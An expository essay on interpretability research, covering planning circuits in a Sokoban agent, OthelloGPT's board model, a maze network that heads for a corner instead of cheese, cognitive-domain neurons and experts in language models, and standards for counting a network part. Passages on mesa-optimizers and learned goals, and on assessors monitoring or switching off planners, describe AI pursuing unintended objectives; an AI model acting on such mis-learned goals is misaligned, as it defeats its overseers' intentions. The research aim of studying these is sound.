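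Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how another agent of this design builds its plans. The agent's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. They identified 59 of these as path channels. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box or the agent will move right from there.

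Small sets of weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen the path by spreading activity from each square to the next. Suppose a box has to move six squares to the right. The plan starts with activity at square 1, where the box is, and at square 6, next to the target. If each extension adds one square at both ends, squares 2 and 5 become active next, then 3 and 4, which completes the path. Obstacles produce negative values, and the same kernels spread these back along the path until the path disappears. When two routes compete for one box, the more active route suppresses the other.

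To test whether the agent needs these path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. This lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. There are more than 37 path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share solved by 41.3%.

The agent uses the same kernels for every board, and only the activity they work on changes. It was trained on 10 by 10 boards, but it could solve a 40 by 40 board after the researchers made the kernels 1.4 times as strong, which stabilized longer paths. They found similar kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

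The network's design explains part of this. It applies the same weights at every square, so a way of extending paths that it learns in one corner works everywhere. But transformers also apply the same weights at every token, so weight sharing cannot be the whole explanation. The agent also has just one task, and nearly every puzzle requires planning, whereas most words in a text can be predicted without it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that language models first learn to plan where planning most improves their predictions.

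Even a network with only one task may depend on planning for only some inputs. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess program Leela internally represents its best future moves, but that these representations were crucial to its choice of move only in certain positions.

### A board updated by local rules

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a player traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their own colour. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so predicting legal moves from a written record of the game requires some way of tracking the colours.

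*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained on such records without being told the rules or shown a board. Probes could read the state of the board from its hidden states. In at least some situations, editing the hidden states to represent a different board changed the predicted moves to match. This internal representation of the board meets the definition of a world model given earlier.

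In that study, linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity values, did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work when trained to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. Suppose the activity along some direction is +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, which averages to 0, as it does for a white disc. A linear probe trained on both players' turns therefore cannot tell the two colours apart along this direction. The network had a simple code for the board that stayed the same from turn to turn, but researchers could not read it easily until they labelled discs relative to the player to move.

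*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the network's procedure as updating its representation of the board, then using that representation to predict legal moves. The network has 25 million parameters and gets more than 99% of its moves right.

The evidence suggests that the updating step uses many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board, although a more compact method could exist alongside them. For example, one rule might flip the disc on d4 when the player has just moved to c4, the opponent holds d4 and the player holds e4. A separate rule would cover the same pattern one row down. The network receives each square as a separate token, with nothing to indicate which squares are neighbours, so it cannot simply reuse a rule in a new place as the Sokoban agent can.

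The world model's directions for each square therefore stay the same from game to game, but different rules set their values in different positions. An assessor could use these directions to read the board without knowing the rules. However, a faulty rule would cause errors only in the positions it covers, so accurate readings in common positions would be weak evidence of accuracy in rare ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* found hints that the network has more than one circuit for predicting legal moves near the end of a game, so how it uses the board may also depend on the input.

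### A goal that the network sometimes ignores

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead.

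The choice depended partly on the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances, including that from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, making a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for route length, which suggests that the network responds to how close the cheese looks.

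Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and pursues different ones in different contexts. But a single fixed rule, such as heading for the corner unless the cheese is near, would also fit these results, so the evidence from inside the network is more informative.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels whose activity marks the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also carry some other information that affects behaviour. Setting one value in one channel, out of 32,768 values at that stage, often sent the network toward a place the researchers chose.

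This control was incomplete. The researchers scored it by the typical probability of each step along the route to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese worked even better, so other parts of the network must also track its position.

The network's tendency to go to the corner seems to be partly separate from its tendency to go to the cheese. When the researchers measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's activity and subtracted that difference, the network became less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a different vector, derived from mazes with a higher top-right point, made it more likely to go to the corner. The two edits could be combined without cancelling each other's effects, which would be surprising if a single mechanism weighed both destinations. But each vector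 worked in only one direction, since adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking and subtracting the corner vector did not reduce corner-seeking.

A network can also have a preference that isn't stored in any particular place. The Sokoban agent lost 0.1 points of reward for every step during training, so shorter solutions were better, and it does tend to choose shorter paths. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity in its path channels does not represent the length of a path. The agent usually chooses the shorter path because the kernels finish building it first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The preference therefore comes from how the planner runs, not from anything stored in those channels.

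### Parts named after human abilities

Some researchers look for broader parts that correspond to human mental abilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* covers 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The researchers studied six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They paired each problem with a slightly altered one that has a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated each neuron's importance as

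importance = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient

The gradient here measures how much the right answer's lead over the alternative would grow if the activation rose slightly. If a neuron's activation is 2 on the original and 0.5 on the altered version, and the gradient is 0.4, its importance is (2 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6.

The researchers compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each task. The average overlap was 12.9% between two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. They then ran the model on a problem from one task, but set the top neurons for another task to the activations they would have on the altered version of that problem.

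| Domain of the neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain (points) | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Formal reasoning accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs, so the averages in the last row mostly reflect arithmetic, logic and code. The effect for social reasoning is much smaller.

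Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which could make them use similar neurons whatever reasoning they require. The researchers checked this with GPT-2, an older model that could not solve the reasoning tasks. It used different neurons for language than for the other tasks, but its neurons did not divide by the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer division depends on being able to do the tasks, though GPT-2 may also represent the meaning of the problems less precisely. Further controls for similarity of meaning supported the researchers' interpretation.

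The domains are still loose groupings, since the top neurons of tasks in the same domain overlap by only 12.9%. None of the domains corresponds to a planner or a goal. If a model plans in some coding tasks and improvises in others, as Gemma-2-2B does, averaging over the formal reasoning domain combines the two.

Expert routing comes in with AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, who built named parts into language models instead of searching for them. They divided each layer of a pretrained model into four experts, called Language, Logic, Social and World, and trained the result in three stages:

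1. They trained only the experts, on a small dataset designed to give each one a different starting specialty.
2. They froze everything except the router, which learned to choose among the experts on the same data.
3. They trained the whole model on a large set of ordinary instructions.

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* reports that the experts kept their specialties through the last stage. The router sent arithmetic mostly to the Logic expert and social situations to the Social expert, while the Language expert was consistently active in the early layers. Removing the Logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the Social expert slightly raised them. On two broader tests, some groups of questions depended on particular experts, but others drew on several.

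AlKhamissi and colleagues also applied tests that neuroscientists use to locate abilities in the brain. In an early version of the work, the test for language picked out units in the Language expert, and the test for demanding reasoning mainly picked out the Logic expert. The test for understanding other people's thoughts did not pick out the Social expert. They attribute this to having too few test examples. An expert's name therefore reflects the data that shaped it and does not prove what the expert does.

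The World expert is named after a brain network that is active when people recall the past, imagine the future or follow a story. It is not a world model in the sense defined earlier. If the language model has a world model, it could be in the hidden states, which all four experts can read and change. No expert is dedicated to planning, which might occur in the Logic expert for a proof and in the Language expert for a rhyme. Researchers could test this by applying the criteria of Nainani and colleagues to a model with expert layers and recording which experts produce the planning features at each token.

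## When a part assembled for each input counts as the same part

Suppose researchers ran that test and found that one set of experts produces the planning features in verse and a different set produces them in code. They could report one planner, two planners or no lasting planner, depending on their standard for calling something the same part. Four standards are plausible.

| Standard | What has to stay the same | Test |
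|---|---|---|
| Location | The active units | Record which units are active each time the function operates |
| Stored disposition | The weights and the rule that calls on them, even while they are idle | Predict from the weights and the rule when the part will run and what it will do |
| Causal role | The inputs, outputs and interface, whichever units do the work | Replace one set of units, or its output, with another |
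| Joint editability | The effect of a change | Make one change and check that it alters the function wherever the function appears |

An invented example helps show where they disagree. A network steers a delivery cart through warehouses and streets. One of its layers has six experts and runs two at a time. As the cart nears a junction, this layer computes which way the cart must turn at the following junction, so that later layers can choose the correct lane now. Experts 1 and 2 do this planning in warehouses, and experts 3 and 4 do it in streets. Experts 5 and 6 run when there is no junction ahead. Expert 2 also helps read shelf labels while the cart is unloading.

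### Location and shared units

Location is the most useful standard when a part stays in one place, because an assessor can then monitor the part and switch it off. Some brain injuries seem to destroy one ability and spare the rest, which suggests that each ability has its own place in the brain. Max Coltheart based a method in neuropsychology on this argument. Anderson (2010) replies in *Neural reuse* that local damage can also cause specific deficits in systems without modules, and that most brain injuries affect several abilities.

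The main difficulty is that one unit can serve several functions. Expert 2 is active both during planning and when the cart is only reading labels. In a review of 1,469 brain-scan experiments, Anderson found that a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of 11 kinds of task, which included vision, emotion and mathematics. Anderson adds that the pattern is the same in much smaller regions, but the figures in Anderson and Penner-Wilger (2013), *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain*, are less clear. Regions were active in nine kinds of task on average when the researchers divided the brain into 78 regions, but in only five when they divided it into 1,054. However, each small region had data from only about ten experiments. Ten experiments spread at random over 11 equally common kinds of task would cover about seven of them, so the small number of experiments could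 explain much of the drop.

A defender of location could say that a function belongs to a combination of units and not to any single one. Anderson (2015), in *Précis of After Phrenology*, which summarizes a 2014 book, describes the brain in similar terms. Each neural element belongs to many overlapping coalitions and works with different partners at different times. Anderson and Penner-Wilger measured this with

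overlap = 2 × number of shared items / (items in network 1 + items in network 2)

where the items are either brain regions or links between them. Two regions count as linked if the same experiments activate both more often than chance would predict. In the earlier example of four units that change partners with the type of input, the overlap would be 8/8 = 1 for units and 0/4 = 0 for links.

Across ten kinds of task, the average overlap was 0.60 for regions and 0.09 for links, compared with 0.50 and 0.14 in random networks of the same size. Most of the contrast between regions and links is therefore because a network has far more possible links than regions. But regions still overlapped more than in the random networks and links overlapped less, as reuse predicts.

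Looking for combinations would solve the problem of expert 2, which plans only when expert 1 is also running, but it would not help in the streets, where neither runs.

### Dispositions that are idle most of the time

A person who values friendship still values it while doing a tax return. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, builds on this kind of observation. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as influences on decisions, called shards, that particular contexts activate. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet or tell a joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations.

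*Shard Theory*, an Alignment Forum page about the research programme, applies the same idea to artificial networks. Training strengthens the circuits behind a rewarded shard, which makes the shard more likely to activate on similar inputs. If this is right, it is normal for a goal to be inactive on most inputs. The maze network could have two such goals, the cheese and the corner, each with its own triggers.

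In Anderson's theory of the brain, a local circuit has one fixed "working", the low-level operation it performs, and many "uses", the purposes that operation serves. A stored disposition could therefore persist while its uses change. Some neurons are less constant, however. *Allocating structure to function* (Anderson and Finlay, 2014) describes a neuron in the worm *C. elegans* that can direct the animal either toward or away from the same smell, depending on which signalling chemicals are present. The weights of a trained artificial network do not change in this way, so the standard is easier to apply there.

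But this standard may be too easy to meet. The whole network also has fixed weights and a fixed rule for using them, and it is disposed to plan on some inputs. Without a limit on what counts as part of the planner, the planner is the entire network, including the parts that read shelf labels. Defining a shard as a context-activated computation that steers behaviour does not set that limit either, because it leaves open where one shard ends and the next begins.

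One way to set a limit is to include only what the function needs, as parameter decomposition tries to do.

Another comes from Herbert Simon, who argued in 1962 that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable". Their parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Suppose there are two rooms of two cubicles each, with temperatures T₁ and T₂ in one room and T₃ and T₄ in the other. With invented rates of heat flow, the first cubicle changes by

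dT₁/dt = 10(T₂ − T₁) + 0.1(T₃ − T₁) + 0.1(T₄ − T₁)

degrees per hour, and the others follow the same pattern. A difference between two cubicles in the same room then shrinks at a rate of 20.2 per hour and halves about every two minutes. A difference between the average temperatures of the rooms shrinks at a rate of 0.4 and halves about every 104 minutes. After a quarter of an hour, one thermometer per room is enough to predict what the building will do next.

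By analogy, a group of experts would be a component if the rest of the network depended on it only through a few summary values, such as the planned turn in the case of a planner. The planner would include the weights that produce those values but not the weights that only use them.

*Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that nonlinear causes are a problem for this idea, because a weak interaction can then have a large effect. In a router, for example, a slight influence can decide a near-tie between two experts. Weak links between groups are therefore not enough, and researchers also need to check that small disturbances from outside a group do not change which experts run.

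### The same role in different units

*C. elegans* avoids the smell of octanol using different sets of neurons depending on how recently it has eaten, according to research that Anderson and Finlay quote. In well-fed worms, the response depends almost entirely on a type of neuron called ASH. After an hour without food, it depends on ASH and two other types. Philosophers use the term multiple realization when different physical parts can perform the same function, as a pendulum or a quartz crystal can regulate a clock. The worm is only a partial example, since ASH is involved in both cases. The two sets of neurons also may not process the smell in the same way, even though both lead the worm to avoid it.

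The argument for counting by role is that an assessor usually cares about what a planner responds to and what it causes. If a planner would send the cart to a forbidden destination, the danger is the same whichever experts run. A theory of the mind can also remain intact when one of its modules is matched to a different part of the brain. ACT-R, a theory that divides the mind into eight modules, includes a goal module that its developers have matched to one brain region. Anderson argues that if a set of scattered regions turned out to match it better, this would be progress for ACT-R.

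The risk is that an observer can find a role in almost anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system's behavioural objective as the objective its behaviour appears to serve. Even a bottle cap has one, because an observer can define an objective that equals 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. If a behavioural description were enough to show that a system has a goal, every network would have one, and we could predict nothing from knowing that.

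Hubinger and colleagues therefore define an optimizer by its internal structure. It has to search through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. They stress that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network running the search, not a smaller agent inside it. Their definition excludes the bottle cap but doesn't require the search to happen in any particular part of the network.

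It may rule out too much. For example, a search for a stored objective could miss the Sokoban agent's preference for shorter routes. Shard theory also allows values that steer behaviour without any search, and Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Other parts, such as a world model, may not involve search at all.

A more general reply is to require researchers to swap the sets of units that are claimed to be the same part. They can transplant one set's output to an input that another set normally handles, or they can make the first set process that input itself. Neither swap is possible if the part exists only in an observer's description.

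Whether a swap reveals a difference also depends on the inputs used. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. Its objective could be to reach a door or to reach something red, and either would produce the same behavior in those mazes. Similarly, experts 1 and 2 might steer the cart toward doors while experts 3 and 4 steer it toward red objects. The two pairs would appear to have the same role until someone tested them with a blue door.

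### Whether one edit is enough

Engineers who want to repair a network may not care how many planners it has, as long as one change fixes all the planning. Anderson discusses a related view held by the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who compares the mind to a hi-fi system whose owner can replace the speakers and keep the tape deck. On this view, a module is a part that can change separately from the rest.

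Carruthers borrows an argument from Simon for expecting such parts. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 pieces. One builds each watch in a single run, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the phone rings. The other first builds stable units of ten pieces, then combines ten units at a time. With a 1% chance of interruption at each step, the first watchmaker needs about 2.3 million steps per watch on average and the second about 1,200. (Simon's own rougher estimate was that the first would take about 4,000 times as long.) Complex systems that develop gradually should therefore tend to consist of separate units.

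Anderson replies that a system can also gain functions gradually by combining old parts in new ways, which leaves the functions entangled. Gradient descent is even less like watchmaking, because it adjusts weights in many parts of a network at once and does not start again from loose pieces after a bad step.

Anderson thinks the brain is more like a boom-box than a hi-fi. If a boom-box's radio and tape player share a chip, changing it to improve one may affect the other. Anderson cites findings that changes in the motor system through use also affect language, and that children understand what they read better after handling objects. These findings could have other explanations, and a joint effect is not enough to show that two functions are the same, since one change can affect both the radio and the tape player. A good edit to planning has to change it wherever it occurs and leave everything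 else alone.

Even then, the evidence covers only the inputs that researchers tested. Suppose one edit changes the cart's planning as intended in all of 300 randomly chosen situations. With 95% confidence, it fails in fewer than about 1% of such situations, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The cart might also visit tunnels, where experts 5 and 6 do the planning. If tunnels make up one situation in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that the 300 tests include none, and the edit could then fail in every tunnel without anyone noticing. Testing each known kind of input separately and searching for inputs on which the edit fails would both help, but neither guarantees that researchers have thought of every kind.

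A failed edit can also be misleading. Gemma-2-2B plans some tokens and generates others without planning, so changing its planning features may have no effect on a token because the model did not plan it. Researchers need to establish that the function is operating on an input before they count the result as evidence.

### The cart with a shared interface

Suppose first that both pairs of experts read the destination from the same direction in the hidden state and write the planned turn along the same unit vector p. Each pair writes +1 for left and −1 for right, with each expert supplying half of the value. Later layers read this value to determine the lane, and no other part writes along p.

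The network has two planners if we count by location, because different experts run in warehouses and streets. But there is a good case for counting them as one planner based on their shared role. If experts 3 and 4 write +1 in a street run and researchers copy that value into a warehouse run, the cart moves to the left lane, just as it would if experts 1 and 2 had written it.

This shows that the pairs use the same code, but not that they can replace each other. To test that, the researchers would have to make the router run experts 3 and 4 in a warehouse. If the cart still plans correctly, the pairs are interchangeable, and an assessor who switches off experts 1 and 2 may not stop the planning. If it fails, each pair can plan only in its own surroundings, so the two share an interface but only part of a role.

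Under the disposition standard, all four experts and the router weights that select them can count as one planner. The shared output is a reason to group these weights and leave out the label-reading. But an observer interested in the knowledge stored in each pair could just as reasonably count two dispositions.

For editability, the answer depends on where the edit is. If h is the hidden state just after the experts have run, researchers can reverse every plan with

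new h = h − 2(p · h)p

which turns +1 into −1. The cart then prepares for the wrong turn in both warehouses and streets. If the researchers instead retrain expert 1 to avoid left turns, only the warehouse plans change. The first edit acts on the message that both pairs send and does not change how either of them plans. It would work equally well if the two pairs used completely different methods, so it is evidence of a shared plan format more than of a single planner.

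### The cart with separate interfaces

Now suppose experts 3 and 4 read the destination from a different direction and write the turn along a direction q, perpendicular to p. Other weights in the later layers read q. In street runs, the hidden state has no component along p (p · h = 0), so the same edit leaves it unchanged. Copying a street plan into a warehouse run also has no effect, because the weights that choose a lane there do not read q.

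| Standard | Shared interface | Separate interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Two planners | Two planners |
| Stored disposition | One or two, depending on the grouping | Two, unless the whole network counts |
| Causal role | One, if the pairs are interchangeable | Two |
| Joint editability | One for edits to the plan, two for edits to the experts | Two |

If the interfaces are separate, the network has one planner only in the behavioural sense that it plans in both warehouses and streets. Knowing this would not help anyone predict how a change to the warehouse experts would affect what happens in streets.

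Mixed inputs would also reveal whether the experts share an interface. Anderson argues that shared circuits cause animals little trouble because animals seldom face all their problems at once. But a cart leaving a warehouse through a loading bay faces both of its problems together, and the router might select experts 1 and 3. With a shared interface, their half-strength plans add up to a full plan if they agree and cancel out if they don't. With separate interfaces, each set of later weights receives a plan at half strength, and the two plans may conflict.

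By the standards of role and editability, the network could have two planners but only one goal. An earlier layer might store one destination and copy it to both of the directions that the experts read. Changing the stored destination would then redirect the cart in both warehouses and streets, which no single edit to the experts would do. An assessor who looked only at the six experts would find the planners but miss the stored destination they share.
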